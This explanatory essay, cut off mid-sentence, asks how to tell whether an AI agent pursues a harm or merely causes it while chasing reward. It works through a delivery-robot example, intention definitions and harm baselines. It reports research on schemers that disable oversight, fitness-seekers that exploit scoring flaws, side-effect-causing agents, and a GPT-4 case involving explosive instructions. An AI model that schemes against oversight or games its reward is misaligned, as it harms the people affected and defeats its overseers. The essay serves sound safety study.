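# Telling harm an AI agent pursues from harm that merely accompanies its reward

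## Why harm that comes with reward looks like harm that is wanted

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions, with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. Some agents steer robots, and others do computer work such as writing code or sending messages. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The result is a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. In most current systems the policy consists of a very large set of numerical weights, and nobody can tell what the agent is trying to achieve just by reading them.

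People infer an agent's aims largely from its behaviour. But if damage almost always accompanies the reward, an agent working for the reward and an agent working for the damage will do the same things. Statisticians call this a confound, meaning that two possible causes vary together, so the data cannot show which one is responsible. The confound is easy to overlook when an agent acts resourcefully. For example, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes recent agents as acting "autonomously and maliciously". An observer can see an agent act without direction, but malice is a motive, and damage alone does not establish it.

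### A robot that keeps finding the flower bed

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a house. It earns 10 points for each parcel, in training and in use, and nothing else affects its score. The fastest route runs through a gap in a hedge and across a flower bed, where the robot's wheels crush one plant on each round trip. A paved path around the garden takes more than twice as long. The robot can choose only its route. It cannot leave the depot without a parcel or linger in the flower bed.

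The owner nails a board across the gap. The next day the robot finds another gap in the hedge that leads into the same bed, and plants keep dying. The owner concludes that the robot wants to crush them.

| Route | Minutes per round trip | Parcels per hour | Points per hour | Plants crushed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gap | 4 | 15 | 150 | 15 |
| Second gap | 5 | 12 | 120 | 12 |
| Paved path | 10 | 6 | 60 | 0 |

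The points and the crushed plants put the three routes in the same order. A robot that wants parcels delivered takes the first gap, and when the board goes up it takes the second. So does a robot that wants plants crushed. (It might also want the points rather than the parcels, but that makes no difference to the plants.) The effect on the owner's beliefs follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(second gap | wants plants) ÷ P(second gap | wants parcels)

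The two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1. An owner who thought the robot's aim was fifty times more likely to be parcels than plants should still think so after watching it. Blocking more gaps does not help if each new gap also leads into the bed and is quicker than the path, because even ten such observations would leave the odds unchanged.

This is surprising because adaptive pursuit, finding a new route to an outcome when the old one is blocked, is normally good evidence of a goal. Someone who finds a shop's front door locked and walks round to the back probably wanted to get into the shop. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of intention on how an agent would adapt if its circumstances changed. The owner's board did produce some evidence of this sort. A robot repeating a movement that had been rewarded in the past would probably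 have driven into the board, whereas this one went looking, which suggests that it was pursuing something. But the board changed only the route. Parcels and plants still went together, so the robot's response could not show which of them it was looking for.

The robot turned down the harmless paved path, but that doesn't settle whether it wanted to harm the flowers. The path would have earned it 60 fewer points an hour than the second gap, so a robot that cares about parcels and is indifferent to flowers would also turn it down.

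### Four relations between an agent and a harm

"Wants plants crushed" is also too coarse a description. A crushed plant can affect the robot's choice in two ways and fail to affect it in two others, and robots of all four kinds could leave the same tracks in the bed.

Suppose that during training a crushed plant came shortly before every reward, and the policy learned to aim for crushed plants. The resulting robot pursues harm as an end, so it would cross the bed even when deliveries earned no points.

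Suppose a thick shrub fills the gap and the robot cannot get through without flattening it. The robot flattens the shrub because the points lie on the other side, which makes the harm a means. If the owner cuts the shrub down overnight, the robot drives through the gap and does not look for another shrub to flatten. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee. It gets beans, operates the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. It resists only because it must stay on to get the coffee. Harm is pursued whether it is an end or a means, because in both cases its occurrence is a reason for what the agent does.

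In a third version, the bed holds low flowers that offer the wheels no resistance. The robot detects them and correctly predicts that they will be flat by evening, but the prediction doesn't affect its route, so the harm is foreseen but incidental. In Ward and colleagues' parallel human case, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Moral philosophers usually illustrate the difference between a means and a foreseen side effect with two bombers, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. The terror bomber aims at civilian deaths to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the strategic bomber aims at military targets and foresees that civilians will die.

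Calling a harm incidental does not excuse it. Lawyers say that a person indirectly intends the almost certain side effects of whatever they directly intend. Ward and colleagues distinguish this indirect intent from the intent they set out to define. Bob's destruction of the car would plausibly count as indirectly intended.

The last robot has a camera mounted too high to see the flowers and a map that marks the bed as bare soil, so the harm is incidental and unnoticed. In a much-discussed case from the philosophy of action, Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way he becomes so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis meant to kill his uncle and did kill him, but he did not intend to do so by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, even solid proof that an AI agent has a harmful aim would not show that it caused a particular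 harm in pursuit of that aim.

Real agents may also mix these relations. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but who would keep the money if she received only one of the three. A robot could also cross the bed partly for the parcel and partly for the plant. "It wants parcels" and "it wants plants" are therefore only two of several possible explanations, although people tend to argue about those two.

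### The same confound in biology

Philosophers of biology have argued over a version of this problem for decades. Some traits spread through a population because they help their bearers survive and reproduce, while others spread because they happen to accompany a helpful trait. Elliott Sober named this difference in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection* and explained it using his son's toy.

The toy is a closed cylinder with a stack of perforated discs inside. The top disc has the largest holes and each disc below it has smaller ones, so shaking the toy sends the smallest balls to the bottom. Balls of the same size also share a colour. The smallest are green in the version Luque (2016) recounts in *From Toys to Games*, and black in Sober's own telling, which the blog Hodges' Model (2017) reproduces. In Luque's version, everything at the bottom after the shake is both small and green. But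 the balls pass through the holes because of their size, so a small red ball would also have reached the bottom.

*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) says there is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the cause. In the toy, there is selection *of* both green balls and small balls, but selection *for* only the small ones. In the garden, the robot's choices favour both routes that deliver quickly and routes that crush plants, but it is an open question which of these two features it chooses a route for.

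Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, argues that "selection for" a trait is an ordinary causal claim, and that scientists routinely check causal claims about correlated things. He is replying to *What Darwin Got Wrong*, in which, on his reading, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together in a population, it is never true that selection favoured one and not the other. Their example was the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. To find the cause, somebody who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can try the whisky without the ice, then iced water without the whisky. Geneticists similarly disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. Even if the two genes always occurred together before the experiment, one may be the only cause of the effect being studied.

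Sober's reply also applies to agents, with two complications. First, a trained policy is harder to inspect than the toy, where anyone can see that the discs have holes of different sizes and no colour filters. Second, some correlations between harm and reward hold in every situation an agent can reach, so we can't test the agent with one and not the other, as we could test whisky without ice.

What training selects for is only partial evidence of what the resulting agent pursues. Training is a sorting process, like the toy, and the robot's training selected for deliveries because the scoring rule counted nothing else. But the rule sorted policies by what they did, so a policy that steered towards crushed plants would have earned the same 150 points an hour and passed the same selection.

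### Why the answer matters

Suppose the owner now lays a new path across the lawn that takes 3 minutes and touches no flowers. Until then, a robot that wants to deliver parcels and a robot that wants to crush plants have had identical records. Now the first robot switches to the path at once, makes 20 deliveries an hour and never crushes another plant, while the other stays with the second gap.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares three kinds of motivation that training might produce in advanced AI systems. "Fitness-seekers" want high reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. "Schemers" perform well in training because doing so helps them gain power later. "Kludges" pursue a patchwork of smaller aims that happened to be rewarded in training. In the post's model, the best-adapted version of each behaves the same way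 during training, including exploiting flaws in the scoring rule when it can. Their behavior differs after release, when the schemer may try to disable oversight but the kludge is unlikely to pursue unfamiliar strategies competently. The argument is theoretical, and the post warns that the model omits the effects of an AI's reflection on its own motives, which may turn out to dominate.

The right repair also depends on the explanation. If the robot never noticed the flowers, a better camera may help, but only if the policy gives flowers some weight once it can see them. If it foresees the damage and is indifferent, the owner can pave the quick route or deduct points for each damaged plant. If it flattens the shrub to get through, an opening in the shrub is enough. None of these reliably fixes a robot that pursues crushed plants as an end. Deducting points might train it to crush only the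 plants that the scoring system can't count. That robot needs retraining and should stay out of gardens until then. An owner who wrongly concludes that an indifferent robot is pursuing damage may scrap it when paving the route would have fixed it. The opposite mistake could let a robot that seeks out plants to crush into a neighbor's garden.

An older experiment shows a remedy suited to incidental harm. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents in SafeLife, a grid game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. In one simple level, the agent earned a point for reaching a goal and learned a route that destroyed fragile green cells, although the reward did not depend on them. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever an action changed the agent's ability to achieve an unrelated, automatically generated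 goal. In one of the harder tasks, agents trained with the penalty earned 111% as much reward as agents trained without it and caused 39% as many side effects. Most of the destruction in that task was evidently unnecessary for earning the reward. The method was less effective in other tasks, and in one it removed only about a quarter of the damage.

For higher-stakes AI systems, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* proposes mitigations specifically for systems whose motives centre on doing well in training and evaluations. It says these systems are in many ways "notably safer" than schemers but still warrant substantial concern, and it calls its own analysis speculative.

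The motive does not determine how bad the damage is. The flower bed loses 12 plants an hour through the second gap whichever robot is driving, and the strategic bomber may kill as many civilians as the terror bomber. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents involving AI agents, found that it was hard to verify that scheming (the deliberate and covert pursuit of a misaligned objective) caused the more severe harms. Misread instructions or a failure to model the consequences of an action could also explain them. The study still describes the harms as real and sometimes significant. It adds that severity depends both on agents' dispositions and on what people entrust to them, so an agent with access to critical infrastructure or large sums of money will do far more damage than an equally harmful agent without that access.

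An agent can also cause pursued or incidental harm without seeking power, meaning control over people and resources that would serve almost any goal. The SafeLife agents could only move around a grid and create or destroy neighbouring cells. A robot that crushes plants as an end in itself may never try to control its owner, the depot or its own off switch, so an inspector who looked only for attempts to gain control would pass it as safe.

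## Stating the rival explanations and what each predicts

To find out why the robot crosses the flower bed, its owner needs situations in which the possible explanations predict different behaviour. Finding them requires a more exact definition of what makes a harm a reason for a choice, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a formal definition of intention as an open problem, and notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in a book on multi-agent systems, called the search for one "the road to hell". The definition by Ward and colleagues is the most useful here because it depends on a change that an experimenter can often make.

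### Making an outcome certain

Ward and colleagues compare the action an agent took with another action it could have taken. They count an outcome as intended if guaranteeing that outcome under the other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow without her, she would stop watering them, so she intends to make them grow.

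The definition handles side effects in the same way. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He values the payment at 10 and the trouble of starting a fire at −1, so burning the garage is worth 9 to him and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the car were certain to burn anyway, these values would not change and Bob would still start the fire, so by this definition he did not intend to destroy the car. If the payment were certain anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 and he would have no reason to start the fire, so he did intend to get the payment.

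By the same reasoning, the coffee-fetching robot intends every step of its plan. It would not fetch beans if the machine already had some, and it would not resist shutdown if nobody could switch it off. These steps are only means, so the definition counts harm as intended whether it is an end or a means. This separates both from incidental harm, but telling an end from a means requires a different test.

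The charity donor had three reasons, none of them sufficient on its own. Suppose she values each benefit at 4 and the donation costs her 5, so donating is worth 7. If one benefit were certain without the donation, keeping her money would be worth 4, so she would still donate. The simple definition therefore implies that she intended none of the benefits. Ward and colleagues solve this by applying the definition to sets of outcomes. If any two benefits were certain without the donation, keeping her money would be worth 8, so she would not donate. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intended all three. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, but she did not intend to receive it, because any set worth at least 7 would still be worth at least 7 without the newsletter.

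In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative. Let U be the agent's utility, a number for how much it values what happens, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller part of Y would satisfy the inequality. For Bob, fixing the payment gives 9 ≤ 10, which is true, and fixing the car's destruction gives 9 ≤ 0, which is false. Fixing both also gives 9 ≤ 10, but the payment alone is enough, so the car drops out.

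The full definition also limits intention to circumstances where the agent made a difference. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who signals to enemy submarines to lead them into a minefield. If the signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever he did. Likewise, the garden robot does not intend the damage that hail does to the flowers, even if it prefers them crushed.

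### Compared with what?

Ward and colleagues built on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which defines intention in two steps. First, an agent intends to affect a variable, such as whether a patient lives, if it would lose its reason to act once that variable was fixed. Second, the agent intends to bring about the value it likes best among those it thinks possible. The paper also introduced the use of sets of variables to deal with a bomber who wants two people dead and would plant the bomb even if it made no difference to one of them.

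Ward and colleagues object to the last step. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm the most utility, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends only the viewing that its recommendations cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a related oddity. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize, but it sounds strange to say they intend to.

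Both definitions depend on the investigator's choices, starting with which alternative action to compare against. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000. He takes the one that would impress his girlfriend over the one that would please his parents. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

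Whether a test finds intent also depends on how the outcomes are listed. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. The person who diverts it intends the collision but not the death if the model of the case has a separate variable for each, but intends the death too if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for somebody who can't imagine one happening without the other. The same choice can change whether an AI agent counts as intending harm, since "get through the shrub" and "flatten the shrub" can be treated as one outcome or two. Investigators should therefore write down the alternative action and the list of outcomes before they run the test.

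### From reasons to behaviour

Checking the inequality directly requires knowing what an agent believes and values, but Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that does not. The experimenter fixes an outcome in the agent's actual environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy. The agent behaviourally intends the outcome if its policy changes and fixing anything less would not have changed it. By this standard, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun did not intend to get the coin, because it ran on to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it.

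The two versions agree under two assumptions. First, the agent must choose the best policy by its own values after any change an experimenter could make. Otherwise a change in its behaviour might be a blunder, and a failure to change might be habit. Second, the agent must choose its original policy over the alternative only when the original is strictly better. Otherwise Bob might start the fire even when the payment is certain, if he lost nothing by starting it. In a test, it therefore helps to make the harmful action slightly worse for the agent, so that an agent with no reason to take it has a reason to stop.

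The first assumption fails when behaviour is habitual, and trained agents may be prone to habit. Many learn by trial and error without building a model of the world, and after training they look up an action for each situation. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such agents can still have intent. They cite an account on which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe that an action might cause it, and act because of that belief. This doesn't require planning, and people's habitual acts can also be intentional. Under the stricter behavioural definition, an agent doesn't intend an outcome if its policy stays the same after the outcome stops depending on that policy, whatever its training rewarded. The stricter definition is more useful to the robot's owner, who needs to know what the robot will do when the garden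 changes.

### The table of predictions

The owner can choose between two kinds of test. In a separating test, the robot can earn its reward without the harm, for example by taking a lawn path slightly quicker than the second gap. Without that time saving, a robot indifferent to flowers might pick either route. In a guarantee test, the harm happens whatever the robot does. For example, the owner could mow the whole bed flat before each trip and leave the routes and points unchanged. Driving over soil should use slightly more battery power than driving on paving, again so that the two routes aren't tied.

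| Explanation | Separating test: same reward without the harm, at a small saving | Guarantee test: harm certain whatever the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as an end | Keeps causing the harm | Stops acting to cause it |
| Harm as a means | Takes the harmless option | Stops acting to cause it |
| Incidental harm | Takes the harmless option | Carries on as before |
| Habit | Carries on as before, at least at first | Carries on as before |
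| Mixed motives | Depends on the size of the saving | May carry on for the sake of the reward |

Only a robot that crushes plants as an end has a reason to stay in the bed when the lawn path opens. That robot has no reason to go there once the bed is bare. The bed must be completely bare, because a robot that wants to crush as many plants as possible would still visit a half-mown one. If the robot flattens a shrub to get through a gap, the owner should watch the flattening rather than the robot's use of the gap, which will continue after somebody has cut the shrub down.

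A robot acting from habit looks like one that aims to crush plants in the separating test and like an indifferent one in the guarantee test, so the owner needs both tests to recognise it. Neither test distinguishes a robot that foresees the damage from one that can't see the flowers, so the owner would have to find out separately what the robot detects.

An agent that values both its task and the harm can produce either result. Suppose a robot values a delivered parcel at 10 and a crushed plant at 3. Using the second gap, it delivers 12 parcels and crushes 12 plants an hour, worth 156 in total. If the lawn path takes 3 minutes, the robot can make 20 deliveries an hour, worth 200, so it switches to the lawn and looks indifferent to crushing plants. If the path takes 4 minutes, it can make only 15 deliveries, worth 150, so it stays in the flower bed even though the lawn is quicker, which shows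 that it values crushing plants.

The guarantee test can miss the same interest. Suppose the owner crushes 12 plants an hour whichever route the robot takes, and the robot can't crush any more. The slow paved path is then worth 96 to the robot, 60 for the parcels and 36 for the plants. The second gap is still worth 156, so the robot keeps using it, as an indifferent robot would. Now suppose the owner instead leaves the plants alone and gives the robot 120 points an hour on either route. The paved path is then worth 120 and the gap 156, so the robot still crosses the bed, although it no longer needs to do so for the points. The two routes are worth the same only when both the points and the crushed plants are guaranteed. The full definition therefore implies that the robot intends to crush plants, even though guaranteeing the crushed plants alone did not stop it from crossing.

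Investigators usually test the harm alone, the reward alone and the two together, which leaves open the possibility that the agent was pursuing something else. A more thorough test would cover every combination of possible outcomes, but Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in practice, since ten outcomes give 1,023 combinations.

### The price rule

The lawn path gave different answers at 3 minutes and at 4, so the result of a separating test means little without its price. A simple rule makes the connection exact. Suppose the agent earns the same reward whether or not it causes the harm. Let p be the price of avoidance, which is what the agent gives up by choosing the harmless option, and let v be the value it places on the harm, in the same units. An agent that wants the harm has a positive v, an agent that dislikes it has a negative v, and an indifferent agent has a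 v of zero. By choosing the harmful option the agent saves p and gains v. It therefore causes the harm if

p + v > 0

Suppose an agent causes harm when avoiding it would mean giving up 2 units of reward. This shows only that v is above −2. The agent might want the harm, be indifferent to it (v = 0), or dislike it too little to give up the reward (v = −1, for example). Now suppose the harmless option gives 2 more units of reward than the harmful one, so that p is −2, and the agent still causes the harm. Then v must be above 2, which rules out indifference, because an indifferent agent would have chosen the larger reward.

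| Price of avoidance | If the agent causes the harm | If the agent avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | v is above −2: indifference fits | v is at or below −2: the agent dislikes the harm |
| p = −2 | v is above 2: the agent wants the harm | v is at or below 2: indifference fits, and so does a weak wish for the harm |

A test can show that an agent dislikes a harm enough to give up reward to avoid it when p is positive, or wants the harm enough to give up reward to cause it when p is negative. A tester can vary p to narrow the range for v, the value the agent places on the harm. An agent that still causes the harm at p = −2 but stops at p = −4 values it at between 2 and 4.

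The rule also applies when avoiding the harm means losing reward. The paved path would have earned the robot 60 fewer points an hour and spared 12 plants. When the robot turned it down, the owner learned only that the robot disliked crushing a plant by no more than 5 points. The 4-minute lawn path would have earned the robot 30 more points an hour than the flower bed, so a robot that stays in the bed values crushing a plant at more than 2.5 points.

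The test works only if the agent perceives the harmful option as harder. If the robot's map shows the lawn as a pond, the lawn path doesn't look easier to the robot, so its refusal to use that path isn't evidence of how it values the flowers. Habit and misunderstanding can also push an agent towards the harmful option, and the tester may mistake their effect for a positive v. One check is to repeat the test with the harm replaced by something harmless, such as bare soil instead of the flower bed. If the robot still takes the harder route over bare soil, the plants aren't the reason for its choice.

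### How much a result should change a belief

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot pursues crushing plants as an end and a 90% chance that it is indifferent to them. The result of blocking a gap cannot change those figures, because it is equally likely under both explanations, which means the likelihood ratio is 1.

A separating test in which the harmful option earns less reward can do much better. Suppose a robot that wants to crush plants would choose the flower bed 80% of the time, while an indifferent robot would choose it 5% of the time, by mistake. If the robot chooses the bed, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16. The odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, and the probability rises from 10% to about 64%. If the robot takes the lawn path, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, and the probability falls to about 2%.

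The result of the calculation depends on which explanations are listed. Suppose the owner also gives habit a 10% chance, which leaves 80% for indifference, and that a robot acting from habit would also choose the bed 80% of the time. If the robot chooses the bed, the probability of a wish to crush plants rises only to 40%, with habit also at 40% and indifference at 20%. Repeating the separating test would steadily rule out indifference but would never distinguish the other two, whereas a guarantee test could. Repetition also adds less evidence than it seems to when all the runs share a flaw. For example, a robot that misreads the map in one run will probably misread it in the others.

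### When the test changes something else

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural definition on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. In one demonstration, a user asked about chewing aspirin during a suspected heart attack, and GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help. In another, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple" instead.

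In one awkward case for the behavioural definition, a user asked GPT-4 to translate into English a French text containing instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and GPT-4 did so. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed to know already how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4, because its behaviour changed once the user was certain to know how anyway.

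Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence mentioned C-4. It would then resemble Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and teaching the user would have been unintentional. Or GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the mention of C-4 may have led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. In that case, they say, teaching the user may have been intentional.

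On either interpretation, the added sentence both made the outcome certain and mentioned explosives, and the mention alone could have caused the refusal. The test therefore repeats the original confound. A tester could check this by adding a sentence that names C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, its refusal in the first test would be weak evidence of what it had intended.

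The ambulance case needs a similar check, because news of an ambulance may also change which medical advice is best. Ward and colleagues present one exchange for each condition and note that a model's responses can depend on subtle details of the prompt. The examples show how to apply the definition but are too few to establish what GPT-4 was generally trying to do.

### Doubts about AI intentions

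Some researchers doubt that words like "intend" belong in descriptions of these systems at all. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that a language model on its own only predicts which words are likely to come next. Saying that a phone thinks we are in the car park does no harm because nobody takes it literally, but language models are so convincing that people may forget they are speaking figuratively. He says a simple question-answering system has no intention to communicate anything, since it doesn't know that a person is listening.

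In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his concern is with how people use words, and he does not claim that no AI system could ever have intentions. He arranges systems in a hierarchy, from the bare model up through chatbots and systems that can run code to robots with cameras. The word "belief" needs less caution towards the top, where systems can find things out by interacting with the world and change their behaviour in response. Agents that act and observe the results are well above simple chatbots.

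*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) raises a related worry about research on AI scheming, which it discusses alongside earlier efforts to show that apes can learn language. It urges researchers to use control conditions, develop clearer theories, rely less on anecdotes and avoid describing AI systems in mental terms without justification, but it does not dismiss the possibility that AI systems scheme.

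The table of predictions avoids much of this criticism, because each row makes sense without mental vocabulary. "The robot wants to crush plants" can become "the robot keeps choosing routes that crush plants when a harmless route is easier and earns the same reward". The owner should keep such a robot away from flowers whether or not it wants anything. The drawback is that the behavioural definition applies very widely. Ward and colleagues accept that any system that adapts when its environment changes may count as having intent under it, and a thermostat that switches off in a warm room adapts in this sense. They consider the definition more appropriate for systems that are better modelled as rational agents.

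Measuring how closely a system resembles an intentional agent would not identify what the system is aiming at. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes rating a system from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria (purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence) and averaging the ratings. The average is meant to guide how much oversight the system needs, and nobody has validated it yet. A robot that pursues parcels and a robot that pursues crushed plants could get the same score, because both would be equally persistent and good at finding gaps in hedges.

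### Purpose and knowledge in law

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, prefer to set aside the question of motive. They argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so laws that require intent might let harmful uses of AI escape liability. They propose that the law presume AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and that it hold the people who design and use the programs to an objective standard of reasonable care. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, they would ask whether its designers were negligent, as with any defective product, because they think it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot acted with malice.

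Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law usually considers people's states of mind. Judging speakers by what they actually knew, for instance, keeps people from censoring themselves for fear of punishment. An AI program has no freedom of speech to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to judge it by the same standard.

This is a good answer to who should pay for the flowers. The garden's owner could hold the robot's maker responsible for foreseeable damage without knowing what the robot was pursuing. But the maker still has to repair the robot, and the right repair depends on why the robot damaged the flowers. A legal presumption of intent is not evidence of what the robot will do on the lawn path.

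Criminal law draws a line much like the one between pursued and foreseen harm. A person acts with purpose if they aim at a result, and with knowledge if they are practically certain of it but don't aim at it. Ashton and Franklin describe how the law treats intentional harm as the most serious, followed in order by knowing, reckless and negligent harm. Harm as an end or a means corresponds roughly to purpose, and foreseen incidental harm to knowledge. A robot that couldn't see the flowers acted with neither purpose nor knowledge, though its maker may have been negligent in mounting the camera too high.

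The law does not always distinguish purpose from knowledge. A standard American statement of tort law (the law of compensation for injuries), quoted by Ayres and Balkin, treats people who go ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain as if they had desired it. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from Ashton's earlier work, somebody puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. The bomber would do the same if the passengers were certain to die anyway, so under the guarantee definition he does not intend their deaths. He does indirectly intend them, and Ashton counts that as murder.

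For other offences, whether anyone did anything wrong depends on the distinction. Ashton and Franklin cite fraud, which involves an intent to deceive, and competition law, which often forbids conduct intended to drive other companies out of business. Suppose a pricing algorithm cuts prices and a rival closes. A guarantee test would make it certain that the rival will close next month, whatever the algorithm charges until then. An algorithm that cut prices only to force the closure would then have no reason to keep them low, while one that cut them to win this month's customers would still have a reason to do so.

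## Measuring how closely the harm follows the reward

Before designing a test, the robot's owner should find out how often crushed plants and delivered parcels go together. That takes two scores for every trip, one for the reward and one for the harm. The harm score should record only what happened to the plants. If it also includes a judgment about the robot's motive, the owner can't later use it as evidence of that motive. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) combines harm and motive in one score. Its judges rate an agent's conduct from 0 to 5, with 0 to 2 for safe or unintentional behaviour and 3 to 5 for intentional misalignment.

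### Choosing a baseline

Counting harm requires a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have the same survival rate, but half of the people the second one kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, the second treatment therefore has an expected harm of 0.1 and the first has none.

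In general, they define the expected harm of an action as

harm = E[max(0, U under the default action − U under the actual action)]

Here U measures how well things go for the person affected, and the default action is the baseline. Taking the maximum with zero prevents the patients a treatment saves from cancelling out the patients it kills.

The investigator chooses the default action. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* gives the example of Alice, who decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she owes him nothing, the default is that he gets no clubs, so she hasn't harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so the same decision does harm him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead defines harm by comparing the outcome with a default level of well-being, but whether an action counts as harm still depends on the default.

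The same thing happens in the garden. Suppose the robot spends an hour using the second gap and crushes 12 plants.

| What would have happened otherwise | Plants lost otherwise | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays in the depot | 0 | 12 |
| A human courier takes the same shortcut | 9 | 3 |
| The robot uses the first gap | 15 | 0 |

When deciding whether to buy a robot, it is sensible for the owner to compare its damage with the courier's. To find out whether damage accompanies the robot's reward, the owner should instead compare it with a robot that stays in the depot. The difference includes all the damage the robot adds and excludes any that hail would have done anyway.

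SafeLife, the grid game in which Turner and colleagues tested their penalty, uses a similar baseline. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) score the agent's task separately from its effect on green cells, which don't count towards the reward. They run a copy of the board without the agent for the same number of steps and compare the results. Comparing with the starting board would take less computation, but it would blame the agent for natural changes. They could also compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, but they point out that the least disruptive action for an agent driving a car might then be to take its hands off the wheel.

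The SafeLife score measures how much the green patterns have changed, based on how many cells differ and how far they have moved. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) describes an agent that destroys a stable pattern by placing one cell beside it. The pattern held four of the board's seven green cells, so the score is 4/7. The paper also notes that an agent can score above 1 without destroying anything if it causes extra green cells to grow. Whether the extra cells are harmful depends on what they represent, which the score doesn't measure.

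### A hundred trips

The owner has to pair the two scores trip by trip, because averages can hide the connection. If half of all trips earn a reward and half crush plants, the crushing could happen on all of the rewarded trips or none of them.

Averages can also hide how harm is spread across episodes. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents in Craftax, a survival game, and counted violations such as killing harmless animals separately from the game's reward. They compared agents that had similar average rewards but were trained by three different methods. In the worst tenth of episodes, these agents averaged 1.04, 1.14 and 2.20 violations. The researchers counted every kill because the game records only the first kill of each type of creature. They checked their counter on an agent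 that never attacked and one that always did.

Suppose the garden's owner records 100 trips. A trip counts as harmful if the robot crushes at least one plant, and as rewarded if the robot earns the 10 points for a delivery.

| | Reward | No reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 90 | 2 |
| No harm | 0 | 8 |

On 90 trips the robot crossed the bed and delivered its parcel. On 2 it crossed the bed but the parcel fell off before it reached the house. On the other 8 it broke down before reaching the hedge. The reward rate is 90 ÷ 92, or 0.98, on trips with harm and 0 ÷ 8, or 0, on trips without. The correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two things always go together and 0 when they are unrelated, is

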